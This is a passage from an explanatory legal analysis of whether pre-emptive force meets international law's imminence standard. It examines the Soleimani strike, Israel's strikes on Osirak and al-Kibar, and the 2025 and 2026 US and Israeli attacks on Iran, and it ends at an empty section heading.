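The United States did not explain in its letter why it could use force in Iraq without consent. *U.S. Drone Strike in Iraq Kills Iranian Military Leader Qasem Soleimani* points out that the letter also did not invoke the "unwilling or unable" test. American lawyers had developed that argument for armed groups and would have had to extend it to a foreign state's officials. Callamard thought the extension untenable because the threat from Iran was not in Iraq. Soleimani traveled throughout the region and apparently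 to Russia, and the same reasoning could expose every country he visited to attack. The United States had designated the Revolutionary Guards a terrorist organization in April 2019, but that designation under American law did not oblige Iraq to treat him as a terrorist.

Washington could have argued that Iraq had failed to control the militias. Esper said on January 2 that he had urged Iraqi leaders several times to do more to protect American forces. That is some evidence that Iraq failed to control Kata'ib Hezbollah, but the United States produced no evidence that it had asked Iraq to arrest Soleimani or turn him away. Iraq's lack of consent is the weakest point in the American case, because it is a problem whether the strike responded to past attacks or prevented an imminent one.

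### Callamard's report and its critics

In findings published in July 2020, Callamard rejected the claim of self-defense. She also concluded that the United States had violated Soleimani's right to life, because she found no evidence that he posed an imminent threat to other people's lives. The United States had also killed nine other people without showing that any of them was about to attack anyone. She accepted that secret intelligence might have shown an imminent attack that only killing him could stop, but thought this "somewhat remote" because the official explanations varied so much. If it had, she argued, the United States should have taken the evidence to the Security Council in a form that protected its sources.

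Pompeo (2020), in *UN Special Rapporteur Gives More Cause to Distrust UN Human Rights Mechanisms*, called the report's conclusions "spurious" and repeated that the strike had responded to a series of armed attacks and would deter more. He did not mention an imminent attack, though he had told interviewers about one six months earlier. His spokeswoman, Morgan Ortagus, accused Callamard of "whitewashing" Soleimani's past, according to Radio Farda (2020).

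A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian research institute, called the analysis in Callamard's report unconvincing and noted that she had said on Twitter, the day the killings happened, that they were most likely unlawful. Her early judgment is a fair reason to read the report carefully. It matters less for her self-defense argument, which she based mainly on the American letter, which anyone can check.

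Callamard's view that human rights law governed the strike, rather than the more permissive law of war, was more open to criticism. She admitted to "genuine uncertainty" about how to interpret the strike's lawfulness. Some legal researchers argued that the militia attacks of November and December 2019 had already started an armed conflict between the United States and Iran. In their view, Soleimani was therefore an enemy combatant and the other deaths were proportionate collateral damage. The Air Force JAG Corps' *The Killing of Qassem Soleimani*, which gives a military lawyer's personal opinion, tests three theories and also concludes that he was a lawful target. Callamard replied that neither government had said it was in an armed conflict with the other before the strike.

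Even if Soleimani was a lawful target, the United States would still have needed a legal right to use force. Any general may be a target during a war, but that does not give another country the right to start a war by killing him.

A lawyer quoted in the International Bar Association's *UN report* defended the strike as proportional pre-emptive action against a combatant who had killed Americans and was planning to kill more. This argument is close to what Pompeo said on television, and it leaves open how soon the next attack would have come.

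### How other governments reacted

Just Security counted six governments that defended the strike as lawful (Britain, Georgia, Israel, Kosovo, Latvia and Lithuania) and found that only Lithuania referred to an imminent attack. Britain came close to doing so on January 16, when Baroness Goldie, a defense minister, told the House of Lords that the Americans were "confident" Soleimani had come to Baghdad to coordinate imminent attacks. She referred to Jeremy Wright's 2017 speech and said the test of an actual or imminent attack had to be met, but left it to Washington to explain how the strike met it. Prime Minister Boris Johnson had already told the Commons that the strike's legality was "not for the UK to determine" because it was not a British operation.

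China, Cuba, Lebanon, Malaysia, Nicaragua, Russia, Syria and Venezuela called the strike unlawful. Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, objected that one UN member had killed another's officials in a third country without that country's knowledge. Malaysia's prime minister compared the strike to the murder of the Saudi journalist Jamal Khashoggi.

Most governments took no legal position on the strike. Many American allies criticized Iran's conduct and called for restraint. When a reporter asked France's mission to the UN whether the strike had violated the Charter, the mission only called for de-escalation. These allies may have approved of the result, but they did not support the American legal argument.

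In a Security Council debate on January 9, the day after the American letter, Liechtenstein and South Africa described what they expected from a government that acts before an attack. Liechtenstein wanted a thorough justification, with evidence of imminence and proportionality, though it may also have been referring to Iran's missile attack. South Africa said that threats must be "credible, real and objectively verifiable". The United States said at the meeting that it had responded to "an escalating series of armed attacks".

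## May a state bomb a rival's weapons program before the weapon exists?

A state that bombs a rival's weapons program usually cannot show that an attack is coming, because the rival does not yet have the weapon it would use. Israel bombed nuclear sites in Iraq in 1981, in Syria in 2007 and, joined by the United States, in Iran in June 2025. Most international lawyers consider such strikes preventive, and therefore unlawful unless the Security Council authorizes them. The best argument for an exception is that a state may strike during its last window of opportunity to prevent an attack, but this requires proof that the rival intends to use the weapon once it has one.

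### Osirak, 1981

On June 7, 1981, Israeli aircraft bombed Osirak, a research reactor that France had supplied to Iraq. Yehuda Blum, Israel's ambassador to the UN, told the Security Council that Israel had exercised its "inherent right of self-defense" against a nuclear threat. The UN Security Council's *2288th Meeting* (1981), the record of the final debate, shows that most of his evidence concerned what Iraq could build. Iraq had refused reactor fuel that was harder to turn into a bomb, had bought equipment for separating plutonium, and was stockpiling uranium before it had any power reactors. Blum also cited three French scientists who had concluded that Iraq already had enough enriched uranium for two bombs and could make enough plutonium for another each year.

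Sigvard Eklund, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, told the same meeting that his inspectors had accounted in January for all of Iraq's nuclear material. He said that to make plutonium in quantity, Iraq would have had to surround the reactor core with a blanket of uranium that any inspector would notice. Blum objected that inspectors came only three or four times a year, announced their visits and could examine only what Iraq declared.

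Even if Blum was right on every technical point, he showed only that Iraq could have a bomb within a year or two and probably wanted one. To show that Iraq would use the bomb, he relied on Iraq's part in three wars against Israel, its refusal to sign an armistice and its leaders' calls for Israel's destruction.

Blum called it absurd to apply the Caroline standard after Hiroshima. He quoted Humphrey Waldock, by then President of the International Court of Justice, who had written that it would be a "travesty" to make a state wait for "the first and perhaps fatal blow". Iraq's delegate then read out the sentences Blum had cut, which showed that Waldock was discussing an attack that was "manifestly imminent" and had gone on to invoke "the strict doctrine of the Caroline".

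The UN Security Council unanimously adopted *Resolution 487 (1981)* on June 19. The resolution condemns Israel's attack as a "clear violation" of the Charter, recognizes Iraq's right to redress and calls on Israel not to do it again. It imposes no sanctions, which Iraq blamed on the American veto power.

Resolution 487 quotes Article 2(4) but does not mention self-defense or imminence, so it leaves open which condition Israel had failed to meet. One delegation said it supported the text because it rejected attacks based on "speculative conjecture" about what a country might do someday. Jeane Kirkpatrick, the American ambassador, gave the narrower reason that Israel had "failed to exhaust peaceful means". Her objection concerned necessity, so a government that thought diplomacy had failed could argue that it no longer applied. The Council also noted that Iraq had accepted inspections and that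 the IAEA was satisfied with them. The resolution is therefore a strong precedent against bombing a reactor that inspectors have cleared, but a weaker one when a country has hidden its work from them.

### Al-Kibar, 2007

In September 2007, Israel bombed a reactor at al-Kibar that Syria had never reported, and few governments protested. In Articles of War's *Israel (and the United States) vs. Iran* (2025), Terry Gill, an emeritus professor of military law at the University of Amsterdam, attributes the muted reaction to Israel concealing the attack and Syria concealing what it had lost.

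Israel also offered no legal justification at the time, which makes other states' silence even weaker evidence of a new rule, because states can accept a legal claim by staying silent only if somebody has made one. Gill adds that the ban on force is a peremptory norm, which a few states cannot set aside by agreement among themselves. A new right of "forcible counterproliferation" would therefore need the support of nearly every state.

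Gill allows that the al-Kibar strike may be one of the few uses of force that other states tolerated although they lacked a clear legal basis, such as NATO's 1999 campaign over Kosovo. He thinks states tolerate such force only when there is almost no chance of a negotiated settlement and the attacker uses no more force than the emergency requires. So other states' silence after al-Kibar suggests at most that a state may get away with one limited strike on a secret reactor.

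### The attacks on Iran in June 2025

On June 13, 2025, Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites, missile facilities and air defenses, and killed senior commanders and nuclear scientists. On June 22, the United States struck the nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. The attacks ended two days later, but both countries attacked Iran again in 2026. In a letter that Iran's ambassador forwarded to the Security Council, Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi called the Israeli attack "a brazen and unlawful act of aggression" (Iravani, *Letter dated 13 June 2025 from the Permanent Representative*, 2025). Iran later cited Resolution 487 against both attackers (The New Region, *Iran urges UN to 'condemn' Israeli, US attacks on nuclear sites*, 2025).

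Israel's ambassador and foreign minister explained the operation to the Security Council in *Identical letters dated 17 June 2025 from the Permanent Representative of Israel* (Danon and Sa'ar, 2025). They wrote of an "existential and imminent threat" from Iran's nuclear and missile programs, but did not mention Article 51 or use the term "self-defense", which Israel's representative had used in the Council on June 13. They called the threat imminent, but a program can be threatening for years without an attack being near.

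Danon and Sa'ar also claimed that Israel was thwarting imminent missile attacks by Iran and attacks by the armed groups it supports. If Iran was about to launch missiles, Israel could have made an ordinary case for anticipatory self-defense and bombed the launchers. But Danon and Sa'ar gave no evidence of a planned attack date or an order to attack, and destroying uranium centrifuges would not have stopped a missile attack that week.

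The American letter followed on June 27, signed by Dorothy Shea, the acting head of the US mission to the UN. In the UN Security Council's *Letter dated 27 June 2025 from the Chargé d'affaires a.i.* (2025), Shea invoked Article 51 and described the strikes as collective self-defense of Israel. She did not use the word "imminent". She wrote that the strikes aimed to destroy Iran's ability to enrich uranium and to stop it from "obtaining and using a nuclear weapon", and she described the danger as a "potential nuclear device". She also listed older Iranian attacks, citing the letter the United States had sent after killing Soleimani.

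The American case depends on the Israeli one, because a state can join in collective self-defense only if the state it is helping has a right to defend itself. The Iranian missiles hitting Israel by June 22 gave Israel that right only if Iran was not acting in lawful self-defense. If Israel had attacked unlawfully, Iran had a right to respond. To the extent that Iran targeted civilians, its response was unlawful and the United States could help Israel stop those missiles, but Shea wrote that the American strikes were directed "solely against the Iranian nuclear programme".

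Both letters also describe a war already under way, which is a separate argument. Without that argument, Israel had to show that Iran meant to attack, that Iran had or would soon have the means, and that the strike was the last chance to prevent the attack.

### Did Iran intend to attack with a nuclear weapon?

Michael Schmitt proposed the last-window test two decades before Israel's 2025 attack on Iran, and he applied it to that attack three days afterward in *Israel's Operation Rising Lion and the Right of Self-Defense* (Articles of War, 2025). Under his test, a state may strike first only if the prospective attacker has "irrevocably committed itself to attack" and is capable of attacking, and the defender will have no later chance to respond effectively. If any of these conditions is missing, the strike is preventive and unlawful.

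The public evidence of intent was mainly speeches and past conduct. In May 2025 Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader, had called Israel "a cancerous tumor" that would be eradicated. Iran had fired hundreds of missiles at Israel in April and October 2024, and it armed groups that were attacking Israel. Schmitt thought it "not unreasonable" to take Iran's leaders at their word when they also seemed to be moving toward a bomb. He argued that the side making threats should bear the risk of being misunderstood, and that a state facing destruction deserves more leeway.

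Adil Haque answered in Just Security's *Indefensible* that Khamenei had mentioned neither nuclear weapons nor military action, and had said for years that Iran did not want nuclear weapons and that using them would violate Islam. Haque considered Iran's two missile attacks in 2024 unlawful, but said each had responded to particular Israeli operations. His main argument was that Iran would be deterred from a nuclear attack, because Israel has dozens of nuclear weapons and would destroy Iran in return, and experts on Iran's strategy agree that its government wants above all to survive.

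Deterrence can fail, so Haque's argument does not prove that Iran would never have used a bomb. But Israel had to show that Iran almost certainly would have. Wanting a country to disappear, arming its enemies and even firing missiles at it are evidence of hostility, but not of a decision to start a nuclear war. An article in *JUSTICE* argues that Israel was entitled to conclude that Iran would fire a nuclear warhead as soon as it had made one. That is the right claim to try to prove, but speeches and conventional missile attacks are weak evidence for it.

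Schmitt's point about who bears the risk also reverses the usual burden of proof. Under the Caroline standard and the *Oil Platforms* judgment, the state that uses force must prove its case, even if the other government is to blame for the fear its vile threats cause.

### How close was Iran to a weapon?

Iran had the material for several nuclear weapons, though nobody claimed that it had a weapon. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) estimates that on June 13 Iran had 9,874.9 kilograms of enriched uranium, including 440.9 kilograms enriched up to 60 percent. The percentage is the share of uranium-235, the isotope that fuels a bomb, and weapons-grade uranium is about 90 percent. The most highly enriched stock had grown by 32.3 kilograms since the previous quarterly report. According to the Associated Press (2025), that stock could have been enough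 for as many as ten bombs if Iran had decided to build them. No other country that has promised under the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to acquire nuclear weapons has produced uranium this highly enriched.

A bomb also needs explosives and a trigger, and one carried by a missile needs a warhead that survives the flight. American intelligence reports in early 2025 suggested that Iran could make weapons-grade uranium within days but was at least a year from a warhead for a ballistic missile. How close Iran seemed to a weapon therefore depended on which step one counted.

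The most disputed facts were whether Iran was already working on those other parts and whether it had decided to build a bomb. Israel told the Security Council on June 13 that Iran had developed triggers, detonation systems and warhead plans. In Just Security's *A New War or a New Stage in an Ongoing War*, Amichai Cohen and Yuval Shany cite media reports that Israeli intelligence had learned of final preparations to test the assembly of a weapon. But Tulsi Gabbard, the US Director of National Intelligence, had said in March that Iran was not building a weapon and that Khamenei had not authorized the program he suspended in 2003. She also warned that advocates of a bomb were probably growing bolder.

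Both sides quote Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA. Nicholas Tsagourias defends Israel in *Assessing the Legality of Israel's Action Against Iran Under International Law* (Articles of War, 2025) by citing Grossi's April remark that Iran was "a matter of months, not years" from a weapon. Scholars who condemned the attacks quote his June 17 statement that the agency had no proof of a systematic Iranian effort to build one, in their open letter *Striking Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2025). The two statements are compatible because Iran could have been able to build a weapon within months without trying to do so.

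The inspectors could see much more of the uranium than of any work on a bomb. They had visited Fordow on June 10, but since February 2021 Iran had not let them check for activities related to designing a nuclear explosive. Their lack of proof is therefore weak evidence that no secret program existed. It still weakens Israel's case, because Israel had to prove that there was one and has kept most of its intelligence secret.

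### Was June 13 the last chance?

Danon and Sa'ar called the operation "the last window of opportunity to prevent Iran from acquiring nuclear weapons". Schmitt's window, by contrast, closes when a defender can no longer stop an *attack*. The two windows may close together if a finished bomb would be hidden underground and Iran would certainly use it. If Iran would keep the bomb as a deterrent, there may be no attack to stop, and Israel would lose only the chance to remain the region's sole nuclear power.

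Schmitt thought Israel might well have been unable to reach a finished weapon. But the timing also reflected how easy Iran was to attack just then. Israel had badly damaged Iran's air defenses in October 2024, and Hezbollah, Iran's main ally on Israel's border, was too weak to retaliate heavily. Israel Katz, the Israeli defense minister, said Iran was "more exposed than ever to strikes on its nuclear facilities". An enemy's temporary weakness is a good military reason to attack, but accepting it as a legal reason would be dangerous because it would reward a state for striking whenever it had an advantage that might not last.

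Diplomacy had not clearly ended either. President Trump had given Iran 60 days to make a deal, and Israel struck on the 61st, but American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet in Oman on June 15. On June 12 the IAEA's board had found Iran in breach of its inspection obligations, a finding the board's rules required it to refer to the Security Council. The same day, Iran announced a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on June 13 but canceled when the bombing began. Israel and the United States maintained that diplomacy had failed, and Iran's defiance gave them some grounds for thinking so. Kirkpatrick's objection to the Osirak strike still seems to apply, since talks and inspections were continuing.

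The attacks also made the uranium harder to monitor. The inspectors left, Iran suspended cooperation, and by September the IAEA could no longer determine where the enriched uranium was. Cohen and Shany argue that self-defense does not depend on success, since Poland had a right to fight Germany in 1939 although it was bound to lose. But Poland was already under attack, whereas a state that chooses to strike first must weigh peaceful means, including inspections, which bombing may end.

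### What each side has to prove

Marko Milanovic, an international lawyer at the University of Reading, wrote within hours of Israel's attack on Iran that it was "almost certainly illegal", according to Middle East Eye. He considered it preventive because Israeli leaders said they aimed to stop Iran from using a nuclear weapon in the future, and because nobody had shown that an Iranian attack was near. Cohen and Shany agree that preventive force is unlawful but defend Israel, arguing that it was already at war. Mary Ellen O'Connell is stricter than Milanovic, and told Mekay (2025), in *Airstrikes on Iran*, that a state may never strike before an attack has begun unless the Security Council authorizes it.

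Tsagourias reaches the opposite conclusion. He reads imminence in light of all the circumstances, as the Chatham House and Bethlehem principles do, and argues that Iran's record, its leaders' threats and the catastrophic effect of a nuclear strike made the danger imminent. He points out that a right to respond after a nuclear attack may be worthless to a small country. That is a strong reason not to make Israel wait for such an attack, but it doesn't show that Israel had to act before Iran had decided to build a bomb.

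Schmitt was more cautious than some of those who borrow his test. He wrote that the operation failed the traditional test, which is based on timing, and that under his own test one could make a "colorable argument" either way. Even the argument in Israel's favor needed a "somewhat liberal interpretation" of all three conditions. For that argument, he accepted hostile speeches as evidence of commitment and the likelihood of soon acquiring a weapon as capability. This interpretation removes most of what made the test demanding. If Iran had not yet decided to build a nuclear weapon, it is very hard to see how it could have irrevocably committed itself to using one.

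Israel's defenders therefore have to prove that Iran had decided to attack, that it would soon be able to, and that neither diplomacy nor a later strike could have prevented the attack. Their case fails if critics show that any one of these is missing. Tsagourias is right that governments cannot publish all their intelligence and that secrecy alone does not make a claim false. But most of what leaked or became public concerned a weapon Iran might have been building, so even fully confirming it would not prove that Iran had decided to attack.

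### When does building a weapon count as preparing an attack?

A terrorist group that buys explosives probably plans to use them, but a state may want a nuclear weapon to deter an invasion, gain prestige or bargain for concessions. Several countries have built nuclear weapons, and only the United States has used them in war. If building them were enough to show that an attack was coming, Iran could lawfully have bombed Israel's nuclear sites.

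The strongest objection to the imminence requirement is that, in practice, a government that obeys it may lose its chance to act. A finished weapon may be impossible to find, and a rival that has one can use it to deter the strike that the law would then allow. This is a serious argument for acting early through the Security Council or for changing the rule, but fear of what a rival may do later is not evidence that the rival has decided to do it.

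Building a weapon could be part of preparing an attack if the state had already decided to use it. In *Israel's Rising Lion* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2025), Davit Khachatryan distinguishes two theories of imminence that require different evidence. Under one, preparations for the attack must be advanced and observable. Under the other, the attack may be further off, but the attacker must have a specific and irrevocable intention to carry it out. For Iran, that would mean a commitment to strike Israel with a nuclear weapon once it had one, and Khachatryan finds no concrete evidence of such a commitment. Even on a broad view of imminence, Gill asks for persuasive evidence of concrete steps toward the attack itself.

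Evidence that leaders had decided to attack might include minutes of a meeting at which they resolved to fire the first warhead when it was ready, orders assigning it a target, or plans to move the government into shelters on a certain date. The Nuremberg tribunal looked for similar proof in German officials' memoranda and diaries. With such evidence, a state might reasonably call an attack imminent while engineers were still finishing the bomb, because only the unfinished work would be delaying the attack. The more work that remained, the more certain the state would have to be, since the program might fail or the leaders might change their minds. Israel has not published evidence of such a decision by Iraq, Syria or Iran.

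## Can an earlier conflict remove the need to show imminence?

On February 28, 2026, eight months after their strikes of June 2025, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. The opening strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei. Iran fired back at American forces and at countries that had taken no part in the attack, including Kuwait, Qatar and Saudi Arabia. Over the next two months American officials changed their legal argument several times. They finally argued, as Israel does, that both countries were already at war with Iran and so did not have to show that an Iranian attack was imminent.

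The ongoing-conflict argument is partly sound, because a state that is lawfully defending itself need not prove a new imminent attack before every battle. But it works only if the earlier fighting was lawful self-defense and had not ended, and the United States and Israel had trouble showing either.

### Rubio's claim about an Israeli attack

On March 2, Secretary of State Marco Rubio told reporters that Israel had been about to attack Iran, and that Iran would then "immediately come after us". He said the United States had struck first to limit the damage. He had reportedly said much the same to congressional leaders in a secret meeting before the war. President Trump contradicted him within hours, and Rubio later withdrew the claim.

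Unlike the later arguments, Rubio's kept the ordinary imminence requirement, because he described an attack he expected within days or hours. Unusually, Iran would be responding to an attack by America's own ally. Eliav Lieblich, in Just Security's *Double Preemption, Imminence, and the U.S. Attack Against Iran*, points out that this doubles the uncertainty of a first strike, because Israel might not have attacked and Iran might not have retaliated against the United States. If each step was 80 percent likely, the chance of an Iranian attack on American forces would be only 64 percent.

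Lieblich tests the claim with three imaginary people. Isabella threatens to attack Ira. Ira warns that if she does, he will shoot Usa, because he thinks this will make Isabella back down. May Usa shoot Ira first?

Suppose the three have no ties to one another. If Isabella has a right to attack Ira, he has no right to shoot anyone in response, and Usa could in theory act first if she had solid information about what was coming. If Isabella has no such right, Usa is still an innocent victim, but it is less clear whom she should stop, because Isabella would set off the chain of events while Ira is the one threatening Usa. Lieblich thinks Usa may perhaps act against either of them, although her motives become suspect if she simply prefers Isabella.

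The argument fails if Usa and Isabella are working together. Usa cannot claim self-defense against the response to an attack she is helping to carry out, because she could avoid the danger by withdrawing her help. She must also use whatever influence she has over Isabella to prevent the attack. Shooting Ira is not necessary until Usa has done both. The United States had planned the operation with Israel for months, supplied the intelligence used to kill Khamenei, and was by far Israel's largest arms supplier.

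Rubio's best reply would have been that Israel was going to attack whatever Washington did, but the United States could still have stayed out and protected its bases. In *Operation Epic Fury and the International Law on the Use of Force*, D'Alessandra (2026) doubts that protection was the real aim, because the State Department did not tell Americans to leave the region until four days after the strikes began.

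### The letter of March 10

Mike Waltz, the American ambassador to the UN, gave the Security Council a different explanation in his *Letter dated 10 March 2026 from the Permanent Representative* (U.S. Mission to the United Nations, 2026). He invoked both America's self-defense and the collective self-defense of Israel, and called the operation "the latest stage" of an ongoing armed conflict. He wrote that any analysis of the threat's "imminence, gravity and scope" had to account for Iran's "decades of consistently malign foreign and domestic conduct". His examples started with the seizure of the American embassy in Tehran in 1979 and included more than 100 attacks on Americans in Iraq and Syria between 2021 and 2024.

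Waltz never wrote that Iran had been about to attack. Bethlehem's factors include a pattern of past attacks, but most of Iran's record already existed in 2016, so it is very weak evidence of when an attack was coming. Iran's domestic conduct, however brutal, is even weaker evidence of that.

Some of Waltz's reasons also seem to describe events after February 28. He wrote that the United States had acted partly to keep ships moving through the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow exit from the Persian Gulf. But the State Department later listed the strait's closure among Iran's reactions to the war, and a government cannot justify starting a war by citing its enemy's response to it.

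A lawyer who helped draft earlier American letters of this kind reviewed this one in Just Security's *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War*. The lawyer points out that the United States did not rely on the events of 1979 when it fought Iran at sea in 1987 and 1988, and that a settlement had ended the hostage crisis. The lawyer also quotes the director of the US National Counterterrorism Center, who resigned on March 17 and wrote that "Iran posed no imminent threat to our nation".

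### Rubinstein sets imminence aside

Reed Rubinstein, the State Department's Legal Adviser, published the fullest American defense on April 21 in *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026). He wrote that the United States "does not rely on a theory of imminence" in this case.

He argued instead that Iran had attacked Israel directly in 2024 and had attacked American forces for years, often through militias. In his view, Israel was therefore already defending itself in June 2025, and the United States lawfully joined it. The fighting only paused that month, because none of the three governments had decided to end the conflict and all kept planning for more. He concluded that the February 2026 operation resumed an existing war, so the United States did not have to show that a new attack was imminent.

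Israel takes a similar position. It said it had killed Khamenei "within the context of an ongoing armed conflict between Iran and Israel". According to D'Alessandra, Israel had already relied on an existing conflict in an August 2025 letter to the Security Council about its June strikes. Rubinstein cites another Israeli letter, dated March 10, 2026, to support the view that the conflict probably began years before 2024.

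### Where the argument comes from

When the Allies landed in Normandy in June 1944, nobody expected them to prove that Germany was about to attack, because Germany had started the war and its victims could keep fighting until they won. Yoram Dinstein, an Israeli scholar of the law of war, defended a strong version of this idea. He wrote that a state may continue a war of self-defense "until the enemy is utterly crushed", and that once war is raging it may destroy the enemy's army "regardless of the conditions of proportionality". The Just Security review reads Waltz's phrase about an ongoing conflict as resting on Dinstein's theory, although Waltz did not cite him. But the theory covers only wars of self-defense, so it does not help a state that started the war unlawfully.

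Rubinstein relied on a more recent American source, his predecessor Brian Egan's 2016 speech on the ISIL campaign. In the text published by Lawfare, Egan said that a state already lawfully defending itself against an armed group need not "reassess whether an armed attack is imminent" before each later action, "provided that hostilities have not ended". This makes sense for a campaign like that one, because the coalition was fighting ISIL continuously.

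Rubinstein wrote that Egan's principle "applies equally" when the enemy is a state, but cited no authority for extending it. He also claimed that a state need not reassess necessity or proportionality, whereas Egan had said this only of imminence. In the same speech, Egan had said that force must be necessary to address the threat that first gave rise to the right to use it. A reply to Rubinstein in Just Security, by the reviewer of Waltz's letter, adds that a 2016 US government report applied necessity and proportionality during an ongoing conflict whenever force could affect other states' rights.

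As a fallback, Rubinstein argued that the operation met both conditions. He said a state facing repeated attacks may use enough force "to decisively end the conflict", even if each attack was small.

### Is a war the same as a right to fight it?

The main objection is that Rubinstein confused the law on when a state may resort to force with the laws of war, which govern how both sides must fight. The laws of war protect prisoners and civilians no matter who started the war, and lawyers set a very low threshold for applying them in order to protect as many people as possible. The capture of a single soldier can be enough to create an armed conflict between two states.

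If an armed conflict by itself removed the need to justify force, a government could seize one enemy soldier and then bomb the enemy's capital without showing that it faced any attack. Russia and Ukraine had been in an armed conflict since 2014, but Russia still needed a legal justification for invading in February 2022, and it had none. The reasoning would also have let Iran, a party to the same supposed conflict, bomb American bases on February 27 without showing that an American attack was imminent.

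Rubinstein denied that he was confusing the two, and the objection does not fully answer him. He also claimed that the United States and Israel had been acting in self-defense throughout, a right that only one side in a war can have. This argument is better, but it requires him to identify the Iranian armed attack that gave rise to the right and to show that force was still necessary in February 2026. Just Security objects that he named no Iranian attack on either country after June 2025 and did not say clearly when the two conflicts had begun. The legality of the June 2025 strikes is also disputed, which weakens the case for calling the next operation a lawful continuation.

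### Had the 2025 war ended?

Iran and Israel stopped fighting on June 24, 2025, under a ceasefire, and Trump announced the "Official END" of the war. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the American strikes had led to "a cease-fire agreement and the end of the 12-day war", and in October the State Department listed the conflict among eight wars that Trump had ended. Rubinstein nevertheless wrote that the parties had made no "unilateral declarations concerning an end to hostilities". Rubinstein did not mention these statements or explain why they failed to count, though Trump's announcement could be dismissed as a boast and a ceasefire is not a peace treaty.

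Rubinstein relied partly on the test used by the International Committee of the Red Cross, under which a conflict ends only when one can reasonably rule out a return to fighting. This cautious test serves a humane purpose by keeping the laws of war in force while people may still need their protection. But it has perverse results when used to decide when a state may attack, because the shakier a ceasefire is, the freer each side would be to break it. Rubinstein even cited the parties' planning for more fighting as evidence that the conflict had continued, which implies that a government could preserve its right to attack by preparing to attack.

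The eight-month pause also weakens the comparison with ISIL. Under Egan's rule, a state does not have to prove imminence repeatedly during continuous fighting. By February 2026, the United States had had months to consider whether Iran was about to attack. It was also negotiating with Iran, which it never did with ISIL. Shortly before the war, Omani mediators said that technical talks would continue the following week, but Waltz and Rubinstein maintained that diplomacy had failed.

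### The case for the defense

Charles Dunlap, a retired US Air Force lawyer who teaches at Duke University, defends the attack in *Three independent justifications for the U.S./Israeli operations against Iran*. He argues that the conflict was already under way, that Iran posed an imminent threat in the wider modern sense, and that its massacre of protesters in January 2026 may have justified intervention. He concedes that states have not established a legal right to use force on humanitarian grounds without Security Council authorization.

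For the first argument, Dunlap cites the criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, which held that the laws of war apply until "a general conclusion of peace". The United States and Iran had not made peace. But the tribunal was explaining how long the laws of war apply, so Dunlap's use of the ruling has the same flaw as Rubinstein's use of the Red Cross test. In Just Security's *Operation Epic Fury*, Ken Watkin, formerly the Canadian forces' senior military lawyer, also treats the operation as the continuation of an existing conflict.

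Dunlap also quotes a stronger version by two law professors, Geoffrey Corn and Orde Kittrie. They argue that the right of self-defense against Iran's attacks on Americans and Israel continues until Iran's "willingness or capacity to continue such aggression ends". This avoids confusing the two bodies of law, and it is realistic about an enemy that attacks, rests and attacks again. But it is hard to know when the right would expire. Iran will have some capacity to attack for as long as it has an army, and its adversaries would judge its willingness, so the right could easily last for decades.

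Dunlap applied Bethlehem's factors to assess imminence and quoted Rubio's warning that within a year or 18 months Iran would cross a "line of immunity", with so many missiles and drones that nobody could act against it. Rubinstein made a similar point in a footnote, writing that the "last effective opportunity" to prevent an Iranian nuclear attack would come before Iran had a nuclear weapon. He therefore defended a very wide view of imminence while saying that he did not need it. Both men were describing the last window of opportunity, and neither showed that Iran had decided to launch a nuclear attack. The factual case for imminence was also weaker than in June 2025, because the earlier strikes had set back Iran's nuclear program, and Rubio himself said shortly before the war that Iran was "not enriching right now".

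The most telling doubts come from Amichai Cohen and Yuval Shany, who had defended Israel's 2025 operation. They thought then that Israel had failed to show imminence but was responding to a continuing attack, because Iran was substantially involved in its allies' war on Israel. In Just Security's *The International Community at a Crossroads Over Iran*, they find the 2026 operation harder to justify. Israel had reached ceasefires with Lebanon in November 2024, Iran in June 2025 and Hamas in October 2025. All were fragile, but major fighting had stopped or sharply declined on every front. The nuclear danger, which had influenced their view of whether the 2025 operation was necessary, was also less urgent.

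Cohen and Shany say Israel might also have argued that Iran broke the June ceasefire by rebuilding its missile and nuclear programs, but they know of no binding promise by Iran not to rebuild them. They find America's own claim of self-defense even weaker, because it requires a very loose reading of either "ongoing" or "imminent". Michael Schmitt had thought the 2025 strikes were arguably justified under his last-window test, but before the new attack he and two colleagues wrote that no similar justification existed this time.

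### The war since the April ceasefire

Trump announced a ceasefire on April 7. On May 1 he wrote to Congress that "The hostilities that began on February 28, 2026, have terminated", according to Axios' *Trump declares hostilities with Iran "terminated"* (2026). The War Powers Resolution of 1973 gives a president 60 days to end hostilities that Congress has not authorized, and that period was running out. But ten days before that letter, Rubinstein had written that the conflict began well before February 28 and "continues to this day".

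The two statements do not strictly contradict each other, because an armed conflict under international law can outlast "hostilities" under an American statute. But Egan's rule applies only until hostilities end, so if Trump's letter was accurate, the United States needed a new justification for any later strike. On May 7 the United States bombed Iran's Qeshm port and the city of Bandar Abbas. According to Axios' *Trump upends Democrats' strategy on Iran war powers* (2026), an American official said the strikes neither restarted the war nor broke the ceasefire. In the Office of Senator Kelly's *Letter to OLC* (2026), senators objected that hostilities had never stopped, because the United States was blockading Iran and both sides were still using lethal force.

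In June the United States and Iran signed a 60-day memorandum of understanding, which expired on August 17 without a permanent agreement, according to Scripps News' *US-Iran 60-day ceasefire agreement expires with no permanent deal in sight* (2026). ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) reported that by early December talks had stalled, the blockade continued and the two countries were still exchanging strikes, though far less intensely than in the spring. The US military said it had destroyed an Iranian sea drone on December 3 that was trying to lay mines in the Strait of Hormuz.

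CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war* reports that Trump has also said it would "make sense" for Israel to resume its strikes once it has a new government. The claim that the United States and Iran are in an ongoing conflict is much easier to support now than in February, because the two countries are still shooting at each other. But continued fighting does not establish who is acting in self-defense. If the February 28 attack was unlawful, the United States and Israel cannot justify new strikes merely by pointing to the war they started.

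## Which states accept a wider standard of imminence, and which reject it?

The American and Israeli arguments about Iran can change the law only if other states accept them, and few have. The United States, Britain and Australia have publicly adopted a flexible test of imminence that weighs several factors. None of the governments discussed here now claims a right of preventive self-defense under that name, although Israel and the United States have come close to doing so. States are more divided over whether a country may act against an attack that is about to happen or must wait until the attack has begun.

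### What governments have said

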